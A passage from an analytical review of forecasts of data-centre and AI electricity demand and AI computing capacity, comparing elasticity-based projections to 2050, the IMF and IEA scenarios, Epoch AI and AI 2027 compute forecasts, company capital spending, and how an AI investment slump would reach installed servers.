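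Kim and colleagues say they are mapping conditions rather than forecasting. Income growth dominates only at very high elasticities when efficiency improves rapidly, but at moderate ones when it improves slowly. Their description of the problem is fair, but the elasticities come from studies of other digital services, such as internet access, and nobody has yet measured them for AI.

### Running the calculation from data centres to the economy

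Both of these studies model how the economy affects data centres, whereas *Power Hungry*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper by Bogmans, Gomez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), models how data centres affect the economy. It uses a computable general equilibrium model, which represents households, firms and governments in 25 regions and 36 industries and finds the prices at which supply equals demand in every market.

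Bogmans and colleagues took their growth rates for data-centre power demand from the consultancy McKinsey and the bank JP Morgan. The rates up to 2030 were 22% a year for the United States, 13% for Europe and 10% for China. The team raised the productivity of the information technology industry in their model until its electricity use matched these forecasts. They also assumed that electricity's share of the industry's costs in the United States would rise from 1% in 2017 to 4% in 2030.

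American electricity supply in 2030 is 525 TWh, or 8%, higher than it would be without AI growth. Electricity prices rise 0.9% if utilities can expand freely, but 8.6% if wind and solar growth slows and nobody invests more in the grid than already expected. When the grid cannot expand, output growth in energy-intensive American manufacturing falls by 0.3 percentage points a year because data centres use electricity that factories would have used.

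The model stops at 2030 and can't test the McKinsey forecast, because its productivity increase is set to reproduce that forecast. It is useful for long-range work because it includes the feedback from AI to GDP. The same productivity increase adds 0.5 percentage points a year to world GDP growth, so a modeller who takes GDP as given and derives data-centre demand from it leaves out part of AI's effect on GDP. Epoch AI's GATE model centres on this feedback. Fan, Wilson and colleagues (2025) list the lack of this feedback as one of two main limitations of their digital scores. The other is that extrapolating past relationships misses disruptive technologies.

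Bogmans and colleagues also report that the American industries that contain most AI companies, data processing and computer systems design, kept growing through the recessions of 2007–2009 and 2020 while other industries stagnated or shrank. This is awkward for any model driven by income, since an income elasticity of 2.5 implies that a 2% fall in income would cut demand for computing by 5%. A long-run elasticity can be right on average and still fail in a recession, so a planner shouldn't use it to estimate what the next recession will do.

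### Two regimes and no rule for switching

A recession hardly appears in the projections to 2050. The pathways describe long-run development, and Fan and colleagues project in steps of several years, so a short downturn could show up only as slightly slower growth. The lower elasticity of −0.5 would also get the direction of the effect wrong, since a slump that held back digital development would raise projected data-centre electricity use.

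The negative elasticity comes from Europe, where Masanet and colleagues estimate that electricity use fell between 2010 and 2017. If the rising European figures that Mytton cites are more accurate, the elasticity for the period may well be positive, and the lower bound of 770 TWh would be too low.

Each elasticity is based on only six regions. Fan and colleagues say they have too few observations for a conventional statistical model, and they call the method a "heuristic framework" for building scenarios. Each elasticity uses electricity estimates from a single source, so the switch from Masanet's figures to the IEA's can't create a false break within either period.

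An elasticity as high as 7.5 also magnifies small errors in the driver. If Sweden's score in 2050 were 1.20 instead of 1.25, a difference of 4%, projected electricity use would be 26% lower. Yet the paper advises readers to trust the differences between countries more than the scores themselves. The projected scores can also exceed 1, the maximum of the UN's actual index. Sweden could improve by only another 6% before reaching that maximum. This would raise electricity use by 59%, so most of the eightfold growth in the worked example comes from extending the index past 1.

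The bigger difficulty is that each bound applies one elasticity for the twenty years after 2030, but data-centre electricity use has not kept to one growth rate for more than about eight years since 2000. A realistic path would switch between the regimes, and the method has no rule for when it should. The next table shows why the timing matters. In each case, use starts at 945 TWh in 2030 and has ten years of 8% growth and ten years of no growth, but in a different order.

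| Order | 2035 | 2040 | 2050 | Total, 2031–2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth first, then flat | 1,390 | 2,040 | 2,040 | 35,200 |
| Flat first, then growth | 945 | 945 | 2,040 | 24,200 |
| Steady growth of 3.9% a year | 1,150 | 1,390 | 2,040 | 29,000 |

*World data-centre electricity use in TWh. Invented growth rates.*

All three paths reach the same demand in 2050. In 2040, however, a grid planner would need more than twice as much supply on the first path as on the second. Total demand over the period, which matters to climate researchers, is 45% higher when the growth comes early.

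The method changes its growth rate only once, in 2030. World data-centre electricity use grows 14.7% a year from 2024 to 2030, following the IEA, and then 4.9% a year to 2050 in the Middle of the Road scenario. Growth in the Australian forecast also slows in 2030, with data centres' share of demand tripling by then and taking another twenty years to double. Shipment data and project lists end around 2030, so the slowdown reflects a change of method, and none of these forecasters has evidence that growth will slow in that particular year.

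The 2030 figure matters as much as the slowdown. The equation multiplies it, so any percentage error in it carries through unchanged to 2050. If the world uses nearly 1,200 TWh in 2030, as Berkeley Lab's projection for the United States would imply, the central figure for 2050 rises from 2,500 to about 3,200 TWh.

### How far ahead to project

Koomey has argued against this kind of projection for years. In a 2021 commentary, he and Masanet warned researchers not to average important quantities over long periods when the technology is changing quickly. According to UC Santa Barbara's *Internet Energy Analysis Pitfalls*, the errors that concern them lead well-intentioned studies to predict massive growth that often fails to appear. More recently, in *Understanding AI Energy Use*, Koomey and Masanet describe AI's effects on energy as deeply uncertain, especially beyond the next five to ten years,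 and recommend caution about all projections, including modest ones.

Past forecasts give reason to doubt projections to 2050, since those of 2007 and 2016 both missed a change of trend that came within three years. Several such changes could occur in the 24 years to 2050, and the technologies that will matter in 2045 may not exist yet.

The planners reply that they can't avoid using a number. In a climate model without an explicit projection for data centres, their demand still grows like that of offices and shops, which is a stronger assumption than any of the scenarios and almost certainly wrong. Fan and colleagues add that infrastructure changes over decades and that they aim to prepare for possible futures, not predict one. A new data centre may also stand for decades, so a city that wants to heat homes with the centre's waste heat has to plan the pipes early.

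The two camps share some researchers. Kamiya, who with Coroamă advised modellers not to project more than five years ahead, is one of Fan's co-authors. Coroamă and Masanet both worked on a study by Wilson, Krey and colleagues, in *Digitalisation impacts on energy transitions and climate targets*, which separates data centres and networks from commercial buildings in a climate model and projects their energy use to 2050. Its cases for western Europe range from 79 to 347 terawatt-hours, with a middle case of 197. The table gives the unit as exajoules, but this must be an error, because 347 exajoules is more than three times the energy the whole United States used in 2000.

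Researchers still disagree about which long projections are acceptable. Kamiya and Coroamă argue that any study looking more than five years ahead should have more than one scenario and should build up demand from its physical causes instead of extending a growth rate. Fan and colleagues meet the first criterion, with five pathways and a low and high case for each. They don't meet the second, because they use an elasticity to an index of digital government and don't model servers, chips or cooling. They chose this method because, they argue, nobody can forecast server shipments for 2045 either, and projections made during a boom tend to absorb its optimism.

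Whether such a wide range is useful depends on the decision. Fan and colleagues gave data centres 1% of the carbon dioxide that the world could emit from 2020 onward while keeping warming to 1.5°C. Even in the lowest case for Middle of the Road, emissions exceed that budget by about 3.4 billion tonnes unless data centres get cleaner electricity than the grid average. To stay within the budget in the central case, they would need electricity that emits no more than about 70 to 100 grams of carbon dioxide per kWh from 2030, compared with an average of 380 grams in 2020. A government can therefore act on the need for cleaner electricity without knowing whether demand will be 770 or 4,300 TWh.

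However, the answer is more sensitive to the budget than to the demand forecast. The paper calls its 1% share deliberately stringent, and the lowest case would fit within a 2% share. The projections are less useful to a grid operator deciding how much capacity to build for 2050, because the top of the range is more than five times the bottom and the method gives no basis for treating one end as more likely than the other.

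## Forecasts of AI computing capacity from chips and investment

Analysts who forecast AI computing capacity start from chips or spending on them, and seldom look past 2030. Most projections to 2050 leave chips out.

### From spending or chips to gigawatts

A forecaster can estimate the capacity that the industry adds in a year with either of two equations:

capacity added = spending on chips ÷ price per H100-equivalent

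capacity added = chips produced × performance per chip

Forecasts from chips and from investment give the same answer if every input is right, because spending equals the number of chips times their average price. In practice, analysts use whichever inputs they can find. Big technology companies report their spending every quarter, but chip makers do not consistently disclose sales. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the top of a 90% range is usually about twice the bottom.

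Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) applies the first equation to growth rates. Spending on AI is growing about 70% a year, and each dollar has historically bought about 30% more computing than the year before, so yearly additions of computing capacity should grow by a factor of 1.7 × 1.3, or about 2.2, each year. AI 2027, an April 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress, uses the second equation. It projects that the AI chips made in 2025 will have the total area of 9 million H100s and 1.22 times the H100's performance per unit of area, making them equivalent to 11 million H100s.

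Converting H100-equivalents to gigawatts requires knowing which chips are in use. An H100 has a rated power of 700 watts, so a million of them draw 0.7 GW. Epoch AI estimates that a whole site draws roughly twice its chips' rated power because of the servers, networking and building, so a site with a million H100s would draw about 1.4 GW. If a newer chip performed 2.5 times as many operations per second as an H100 and drew 1 kW, a million H100-equivalents would be only 400,000 chips, drawing 0.4 GW themselves and about 0.8 GW with the rest of the site.

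OpenAI is the only leading AI developer that has disclosed its power capacity over several years. Epoch AI uses those disclosures to estimate OpenAI's computing capacity. Since OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia chips on long contracts, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* assumes that the chips OpenAI adds each year match the mix Nvidia sold.

| End of year | OpenAI's power capacity | Epoch AI's estimate in H100-equivalents | Power per H100-equivalent | Same ratio in AI 2027 |
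|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 103,000 | 1.9 kW | 1.3 kW |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 386,000 | 1.6 kW | 1.0 kW |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1.74 million | 1.1 kW | 0.75 kW |

Epoch AI estimates that chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025. At 1.1 kW each, these would need 22 GW if all were running. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were running, which would need 17 GW. If it takes six months, about 12 million were running, which would need 13 GW.

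The Decoder's figure of 10 GW for 15 million H100-equivalents implies only 0.67 kW each, probably because Epoch AI's sales database counts the rated power of the chips alone. Treating the 10 GW as the demand of whole sites would underestimate that demand by about half.

### Breaks in training compute

Analysts also track training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train one model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018) estimates that the training compute of well-known AI systems rose 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, and AlphaGo Zero, which played the board game Go. It doubled every 3.4 months, which is roughly tenfold growth a year. From 1959 to 2012 it had doubled about every two years, in line with Moore's Law.

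The 2012 break followed changes in AI research, not a change in the economy. Researchers had started to train on graphics chips, found ways to use many at once and were willing to pay for them. The OpenAI team also found that the "AI winters", periods when funding for AI research collapsed, had little effect on training compute. This is weak evidence about the next downturn, because the team aimed only to get the older estimates right to within a factor of ten. At one doubling every two years, that is more than six years of growth, so a pause of several years could be hard to see.

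Sevilla and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2022 with more systems and described three eras. According to Epoch AI's summary, training compute doubled about every 20 months before deep learning (the use of many-layered neural networks) and about every six months after it. The third era began in late 2015, when companies started to train models with 10 to 100 times the compute of other models at the time.

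Compute that doubles every six months grows 4-fold in a year and 256-fold in four years. If it doubles every 3.4 months, it grows 11.5-fold in a year and about 17,000-fold in four. A forecast that extended OpenAI's 3.4-month trend from 2018 would have been almost 70 times too high by 2022 if compute had doubled every six months. Growth may have slowed after 2018, or OpenAI's small selection of record-setting systems may have made the earlier trend look too steep.

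### The argument that cost would end the trend

Carey (2018) warned within weeks of OpenAI's analysis that such rapid growth would soon make the largest experiments unaffordable. In *AI and Compute*, written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn and Musser (2022) estimated when this would happen. They measured computing work in petaFLOPS-days. One petaFLOPS-day is the work a computer does in a day at a thousand trillion operations a second.

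Renting enough Google chips for one petaFLOPS-day cost about $450. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took about 3,600 petaFLOPS-days and would have cost at least $1.65 million. The trend in training compute implied that by the end of 2021 a model would need just over a million petaFLOPS-days, costing more than $450 million. Lohn and Musser extended the trend beyond that date.

| The largest model would cost as much as | By |
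|---|---|
| The National Ignition Facility, a US fusion laboratory ($3.5 billion) | October 2022 |
| The search for the Higgs boson ($13.25 billion) | May 2023 |
| A year of the Apollo programme at the same share of GDP ($450 billion) | October 2024 |
| Everything the US economy produces in a year | June 2026 |

Cheaper computing would not delay the last date by much, only to November 2026 if the computing that a dollar buys doubled every four years, or to May 2027 if it doubled every two. Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would break within two to three years at the latest, and possibly already had.

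They were right about that trend. GPT-3 used less than a fifth of the 20,000 petaFLOPS-days that the trend implied for its release date. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's 2025 model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 5.8 million petaFLOPS-days. That is roughly a thousandth of what the old trend implied for mid-2025.

But Lohn and Musser also expected AI progress to depend more on better algorithms and applications than on scaling up compute. Developers kept scaling up compute. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% range of fourfold to sixfold. It grew about 1,600-fold in the five years from GPT-3 to Grok 4.

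When a trend becomes unaffordable depends heavily on its growth rate. Epoch AI finds that training costs have risen about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, costs projected from GPT-3's would not reach the size of the US economy until the late 2030s. Rising costs mean that fast growth must end, but they give little indication of what will replace it, which may be another kind of fast growth. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, later judged that private companies could keep scaling up for years within the expected limits of cost and hardware (CNAS 2024).

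### Extending the trends to 2030

*AI in 2030*, a 2025 Epoch AI report commissioned by Google DeepMind, extrapolates recent growth rates unless there is an obvious reason for them to change.

| Quantity | Growth per year | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the largest training run | 4 to 5 times | 10²⁹ FLOP, about 1,000 times the 2025 level |
| Total capacity of installed AI chips | 2.3 times | About 64 times the 2025 level |
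| Power for the largest training run | 2.1 times | About 10 GW |
| Electricity use by all AI | 1.6 times | 1.2% of world demand |

*The figure of 64 times is 2.3 multiplied by itself five times.*

The first two trends can't both continue far beyond 2030. The report estimates that a leading training run occupies about 2.5% of installed capacity. If the run's compute grows 4 to 5 times a year while capacity grows 2.3 times, its share grows 16- to 48-fold in five years. In 2030 it would need 40% to 120% of all AI chips, unless developers made training runs much longer. If total capacity instead kept tripling every year, the share would be 11% to 32%.

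Longer training runs may not be able to sustain growth in training compute. Epoch AI found that training time had grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020 and that longer runs accounted for about a third of the scaling since 2018. It argued that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, and that developers would reach that limit around 2027. *AI in 2030* cites reports that runs have already settled at about two months. If training time stopped growing and no other source of growth sped up, annual growth in training compute would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold, regardless of economic conditions.

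The electricity figures are the weakest part of the report. It gives AI's share of world electricity demand in 2030 as 1.2% in some places and 2.4% in others, depending on whether AI's use grows 1.6-fold or doubles each year. Both estimates start from 10 TWh in 2023, a third of the lowest figure in Kamiya and Coroamă's range for that year. A 1.2% share is about 320 TWh worldwide, which is less than AI servers use in the United States alone in Berkeley Lab's reference case.

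*AI in 2030* names three likely causes of a break: a change in investor sentiment or regulation, shortages of chips or power, and a new way of making progress, such as AI that automates much of AI research. It also mentions that a broader economic downturn or war could disrupt investment. The main projection includes none of these.

### The AI 2027 forecast and later counts

AI 2027 forecasts that the world's stock of AI computing capacity will grow 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. This combines a 1.35-fold annual improvement in chip efficiency, Epoch AI's historical trend, with 1.65-fold annual growth in chip production; the two rates multiply to 2.23.

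The forecast bases its production rate on the two steps it expects to limit factories: advanced packaging, which joins processors to their memory, and production of the high-bandwidth memory itself. Suppliers were planning to expand both by about 1.6-fold a year. The forecast assumes they will double capacity each year instead, then divides that growth rate by 1.2 because newer designs are harder to make. Manufacturers have ample capacity to produce silicon wafers, from which they cut the chips, until 2027. After that, wafers become the bottleneck and growth in chip production slows to about 1.25-fold a year. With the same gain in efficiency, annual additions would then grow only 1.7-fold.

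Epoch AI's later counts allow a first check.

| Millions of H100-equivalents | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 forecast | 8.5 | 18 | 40 | 100 |
| Epoch AI's count of chips sold | About 7 | About 20 | | |
| The same count, if additions grow 2.2-fold a year | | | 49 | 114 |
| The same count, if additions grow 2.5-fold a year | | | 53 | 137 |

The forecast for the end of 2025 was 10% below Epoch AI's count of chips sold, but 13% to 50% above the number probably running. The close match with chips sold is partly luck, because the forecast started too high and then projected 2.1-fold growth in a year when the stock tripled.

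The higher of the two growth rates in the table comes from Epoch AI (2026), which reported in November that quarterly additions had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023, when companies rushed to buy chips after the release of ChatGPT, the rate was about sixfold. The growth rate therefore fell by more than half without a recession, but the stock still grew faster than AI 2027 had forecast.

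The power forecast looks less secure. It puts the power needs of AI data centres at 62 GW at the end of 2027. In each year from 2023 to 2025, OpenAI's power per H100-equivalent was about 1.5 times the forecast's global figure. If that ratio persists, 100 million H100-equivalents will need about 90 GW, about 70 GW more than AI chips needed at the end of 2025. The IEA expects all the world's data centres to add 120 GW between now and 2030. Either chips will become more efficient than OpenAI's recent fleet suggests, or power will limit growth before wafer supply does. OpenAI's disclosed capacity may include some that its chips do not use, which would make the 1.5 ratio too high.

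### Company spending in 2026

Capital spending, the money companies spend on long-lived assets such as buildings and chips, shows whether buyers can pay for this growth. A few companies account for most of this spending. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI.

Fitzgerald (2026) calculates in *Follow the CAPEX* that the first four spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier and 84% of what they spent in all of 2024. Their spending plans for 2026 totalled at least $640 billion in January, $720 billion to $745 billion in July, and $720 billion to $740 billion in October. Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion because other companies delivered capacity late, so the cut reflects a supply shortage.

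Epoch AI estimates that total spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year. AI 2027 forecast that spending would be $600 billion in 2026 and would not reach $1 trillion until 2027. Spending is further ahead of that forecast than computing capacity is, partly because demand has pushed up prices. The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30% in early 2026.

Large technology companies are finding it harder to fund AI investment from their own income. The combined free cash flow (cash left after capital spending) of Google, Meta and Amazon fell from $36.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to minus $45.2 billion a year later, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays Financial Times reporting. The article also reports that four companies lost almost $900 billion of market value after publishing their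 results. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports that five large technology companies issued $218 billion of investment-grade bonds in the first nine months of 2026.

The same article cites a Bank of America estimate that the largest cloud companies' capital spending could reach $1,163 billion in 2027. That is about 60% more than the four companies plan for 2026, though the bank may be counting more companies. If prices fall as they have in the past, spending in 2027 would buy about 2.1 times as much new capacity as in 2026 (1.6 × 1.3). That would roughly match the AI 2027 growth rate, but only if the companies can borrow the difference.

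### Longer lead times

Growth could also slow because larger projects have longer lead times, meaning more time passes between planning a project and using what it produces. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in a company's computing stock adds about a year to the lead time.

| Investment by one AI company | What the company needs | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rented chips | Almost none |
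| $30 million to $1 billion | Its own chips | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | A new data centre | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | A very large data centre or power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| $30 billion | A major upgrade to a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | A new, advanced chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

Lead times matter because investors do not know what a much larger AI system will earn. They are unlikely to fund a thousandfold expansion at once. They will probably pay for a tenfold increase, wait to see the revenue and then decide on the next. Larger projects take longer to produce revenue, so the time between decisions grows.

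At the time of the article, OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of computing equipment, and this stock was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace it would reach $1 trillion around 2030, but Epoch AI expects longer lead times to delay this to around 2035. A delay is plausible, but its length is less certain. The article's central estimate is that each tenfold increase adds a year to lead times. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion is a 67-fold increase, or a little under two tenfold steps, so a simple reading gives a delay of about two years. The 2035 date depends on delays accumulating from one step to the next. The article also allows that lead times might rise by only "4 months instead of 8 months" per tenfold increase, although 8 months is already below its central estimate.

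One counterargument is that xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, while a project of that size normally takes one to two years. Another is that companies can apply for permits before they have the funding. Better tests of what AI systems can do might also let investors estimate revenue before a product is on sale.

OpenAI's computing growth has not slowed much so far. The company plans to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, triple its 2025 budget. Internally, it forecasts a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts of power capacity for 2027. If that means 12 GW, its capacity will have grown 2.5-fold a year from 1.9 GW in 2025, after tripling in both 2024 and 2025.

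OpenAI and its rival Anthropic have been able to grow faster than the industry because they rent capacity that others would otherwise use. Epoch AI estimates that they used 15% to 20% of the world's running AI chips at the end of 2025. If their share is 20% and their computing grows fourfold a year while the world's grows threefold, their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches 80% within five. After that they can grow only as fast as world production. To keep up fourfold growth, the industry would have to more than double its spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion. Epoch AI considers this possible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth. A slowdown at that point would be a structural break in the leading companies' growth that an analyst could foresee from the shares alone.

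### Investment as a result of the model

These forecasts all take spending or production as given. *GATE* (2025), an economic model from Epoch AI, instead calculates how much investment would be worthwhile. It links three steps in a loop.

First, investment in chips, data centres and research adds to "effective compute", which is physical computing capacity multiplied by software efficiency. Second, effective compute automates work. Using more of it for training widens the range of tasks AI can do, and using more to run AI systems raises the amount of work they do on each task. Third, automation raises output, and part of the extra output pays for more investment.

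The model solves for the path that a "social planner" would choose. This imaginary decision-maker sets saving and investment for the whole world to maximise the present value of people's consumption, and in the standard version knows the future perfectly. Growth is restrained because building capacity quickly costs extra and because tasks depend on one another, so those that AI can't yet do limit the gains from those it can.

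In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) report that the model's planner would have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, or 24% of world output. The five large technology companies in the IEA's figures invested a little over $400 billion that year for all purposes, about a sixtieth as much. The 2026 rate of $1 trillion is 4% of the model's optimum. The optimum is this large because the world pays workers about $50 trillion a year. If AI could do all of that work, $25 trillion would be a reasonable price for having it about six months sooner.

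Potlogea and Ho tried to close the gap by adding obstacles to investment. When AI developers could capture only a small part of the benefits of their research, investment in 2025 barely changed. When they added investors who thought there was an even chance that AI could never automate more than 30% of tasks, investment fell to about 15% of world output, still some $16 trillion. They list other possible reasons for the gap, such as expected regulation, taxes on AI profits and the cost of robots, but say they can't identify the main one. They also consider the model's result of 23% world economic growth in 2027 extremely unlikely.

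The economist Ben Golub praised the model's treatment of technology in a review published by Epoch AI, and recommended publication in an economics journal. His main criticism was that the model holds fixed how much human work and AI depend on each other, although this would probably change as AI improves and could alter the results. He also wanted the model to include taxes, subsidies and other differences between what a planner and a market would do. He noted that AI companies may not be investing too little, because they do not bear the full cost of the risks they create. He found the assumption about the cost of fast construction poorly explained, and this assumption is one of the few things that keep the optimum from being even larger.

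Some other critics told Potlogea and Ho that the model ignores how slowly businesses adopt technology and how much physical work needs robots, which would make its growth too fast. Some AI researchers instead thought the model too cautious, because it does not allow AI systems to improve their own software very rapidly without more chips.

In the model's documentation, Epoch AI states that the results are conditional forecasts, not its own expectations, and that the numerical predictions are much less reliable than the broad patterns. These caveats are fair, but they are hard to reconcile with Potlogea and Ho's conclusion that the simulations are some evidence of underinvestment. That conclusion relies on a numerical prediction, the $25 trillion figure, which Epoch AI calls dubious in its own article on lead times. A simpler explanation than underinvestment is that the model leaves out whatever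 makes real investors cautious.

### Whether the forecasts can turn down

None of these forecasters included a recession in the main case, but their methods differ in whether they could represent one.

| Forecast | Driver | Break it contains | Could it produce a downturn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI in 2030* | Past growth rates | None in the main projection | Only if the forecaster changes a rate |
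| AI 2027 | Factory output and chip efficiency | Slower growth after 2027 as wafers run short | No, because it assumes a buyer for every chip |
| Lead times | Past growth and investors' waiting time | Gradual slowdown | No, only slower growth |
| Spending plans | Companies' announced budgets | Whatever companies announce | Yes, as soon as they cut their budgets |
| GATE | The planner's best choice of investment | Faster growth as AI automates more work | Possibly, if the planner is uncertain about AI |

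The AI 2027 method works when buyers want more chips than factories can make, as rising rental prices suggest they did in 2026. If demand fell below what factories can make, chip output would no longer determine how much capacity companies install, and the forecast would be too high by the number of unsold chips.

A cumulative count can also hide a downturn. Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips from its count, so the total can't fall even if companies stop buying. Quarterly additions would show a slump much sooner.

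GATE's uncertainty option comes closest to generating a downturn within the model. The planner starts with beliefs about how much work AI can automate and revises them as results come in. If automation stalled at 30% of tasks, the planner would have good reason to cut investment. That cut would reflect disappointment with AI, and the model cannot represent a recession that begins elsewhere in the economy.

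Spending plans respond fastest, but companies' detailed budgets cover only the current year. Forecasters have to rely on analysts' estimates, such as Bank of America's, for 2027 and go back to extending a trend for 2030.

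## Forecasting through an AI investment slump

If companies cut their spending on AI, electricity use would respond late, because data centres run equipment that companies bought over several years. The delay depends on how quickly operators retire old servers and how heavily they use the rest.

### How a slump reaches the installed base

Suppose that servers last five years and that yearly shipments have grown 30% a year to 100 units. The installed base is the sum of the last five years' shipments (100 + 77 + 59 + 46 + 35 = 317 units), and it has also been growing 30% a year. Shipments then halve to 50 and stay there. In the first year 35 units retire, so the base still grows 5%. It grows 1% in the second year, when 46 retire, and shrinks 3% in the third, when 59 do. The decline speeds up as the larger shipments of the boom years retire. After five years the base levels off at 250 units,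 about a fifth below its size before the slump.

| What happens to shipments | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No slump, 30% growth continues | 130 | 169 | 220 | 371 |
| Halve for one year, then return to the old path | 105 | 144 | 194 | 346 |
| Halve, then grow 30% a year from the lower level | 105 | 111 | 119 | 143 |
| Halve and stay there | 105 | 106 | 103 | 79 |

*Installed base, with year 0 = 100. Servers last five years.*

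All three slumps give the same figure in year 1. If shipments return to the old path in year 2, the slump no longer affects the figure by year 6, because the missing servers would have retired by then.

Shipments may fall less than spending. If spending halves but chip prices fall by a quarter, buyers still get two-thirds as many chips as before. A backlog of orders can also limit the fall. If orders exceed factory output by 30%, buyers can cancel nearly a quarter of them before factories have to cut production. Backlogs were long in early 2026. The IEA puts stocks of memory chips at about three weeks' supply in late 2025, down from almost four months a year earlier.

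Utilisation could outweigh all of this in the first year. The example server with eight AI chips draws an average of 3.9 kW when it is 32% busy. If companies stopped buying but their users' demand kept growing, utilisation might rise to 45% and average power to 4.7 kW. Electricity use would then grow about 26% in year 1, almost as fast as before the slump. If users left instead and utilisation fell to 20%, average power would drop to 3.2 kW and electricity use would fall about 15%, even with the same purchases.

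Operators can also change when servers retire. A company short of cash may keep its old machines. If none retired in year 1, the base would grow 16% instead of 5%. But old chips do less work per kilowatt-hour. If rental prices fell below the cost of running them, owners might switch the oldest ones off a year early, and the base would shrink 10%.

### What the IEA and Berkeley Lab include

Berkeley Lab's range for American data centres' electricity use in 2030, 521 to 843 TWh, doesn't account for a slump because Smith and colleagues don't model market shifts. Their closest case assumes 15% fewer chips, a much smaller cut than in the worked example of a slump.

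Their published figures allow a rough estimate of what a slump would do. Suppose shipments of accelerated servers were growing smoothly towards the 4.4 million expected in 2030, then halved in 2028 and stayed at that level. About 46% fewer of these servers would be running in 2030. National use would be roughly 430 to 460 TWh, depending on how much overhead AI servers carry, instead of 649 TWh. That is well below the published range but still more than twice the 192 TWh of 2024, because a slump beginning in 2028 would come too late to undo the growth already under way.

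The IEA does publish a case with weak investment. It is one of four that extend to 2035.

| Case | World use in 2035 | What drives it |
|---|---|---|
| Headwinds | About 700 TWh | Slow AI adoption, local bottlenecks and tight supply chains. The stock of equipment stops growing after 2030 and efficiency gains offset heavier use |
| High Efficiency | About 970 TWh | The same demand for services as in the Base Case, with more efficient software, chips and buildings |
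| Base | About 1,200 TWh | Industry forecasts of server shipments, adjusted for supply limits |
| Lift-Off | More than 1,700 TWh | Strong AI adoption, with larger chip factories and shorter waits for grid connections |

The IEA described its Headwinds case in 2025 mainly as one of slow adoption. In its 2026 update, it added that difficulty making money from AI reduces investment. Higher interest rates or trade restrictions "could also push outcomes in the direction" of this case, but the IEA doesn't estimate their effects separately. Headwinds also combines weak adoption, which would leave chips unsold, with shortages of grid connections or chips, which would leave buyers waiting.

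Electricity use in Headwinds rises from 485 TWh in 2025 to about 670 TWh in 2030 and then flattens, but never falls. The IEA has kept the case largely unchanged since first publishing it, while accepting that it will diverge from the Base Case somewhat later because near-term investment is so strong. The case therefore now requires a sharper slowdown than it did originally. If the two paths diverged only after 2027, when Base Case use would reach about 635 TWh, growth would have to drop from 14% a year to about 2% for use to end at 670 TWh. That would resemble the second year of the worked slump more than a gradual slowdown.

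A slump could also reduce energy use outside data centres, because AI would bring less economic growth if it disappointed its users. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* estimates that the growth AI brings could raise world energy use by 1% to 4% in 2035. Even 1% is at least 1,200 TWh of fuel and electricity combined, while the gap between Headwinds and the Base Case is 500 TWh of electricity.

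Grid operators' adjustments for the economy don't separate AI from other demand. PJM took 0.5 percentage points off its summer 2026 forecast for a weaker economy, but that figure covers every kind of customer, so a planner could not use it to work out how much data-centre load would disappear in an AI slump.

### A model in which AI's electricity use falls

A stock model forecasts a fall only if the forecaster enters lower shipments. System dynamics, a method for simulating quantities that affect one another over time, can produce a fall through those interactions. In this method, a stock is anything that accumulates, such as the AI data centres in operation, and flows such as construction and retirement change it. Through feedback, the stock also affects its own flows. Revenue from AI can pay for more data centres, while having more data centres can make electricity scarcer and slow construction.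 If construction is slow to respond to the shortage, companies keep opening buildings they had already started. The number of data centres can then exceed what the power supply can support, and must fall afterwards.

Paccou and Wijnhoven (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and electricity*, applied this method to AI's electricity use from 2025 to 2035. Paccou works for Schneider Electric, which makes electrical equipment for data centres, and Wijnhoven is at the University of Twente. Smartgridsinfo (2025) and Techzine's *Schneider Electric warns of AI's impact on energy use* report the results of the paper's four scenarios, which all start from 100 TWh in 2025.

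| Scenario | 2030 | 2035 | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sustainable AI | 620 TWh | 785 TWh | Companies adopt efficient models, chips and buildings, and growth slows after 2029 |
| Limits to Growth | 510 TWh | 570 TWh | Shortages of grid power and specialised chips hold AI back |
| Abundance Without Boundaries | 880 TWh | 1,370 TWh | Efficiency gains make AI cheaper and increase its total use |
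| Energy Crisis | Just past a peak of 670 TWh in 2029 | 190 TWh | AI competes with other industries for scarce energy, and governments fail to coordinate |

Fan and colleagues summarise the ranges as 510 to 880 TWh in 2030 and 190 to 1,370 TWh in 2035. The top of the range is 1.7 times the bottom in 2030 and seven times the bottom in 2035.

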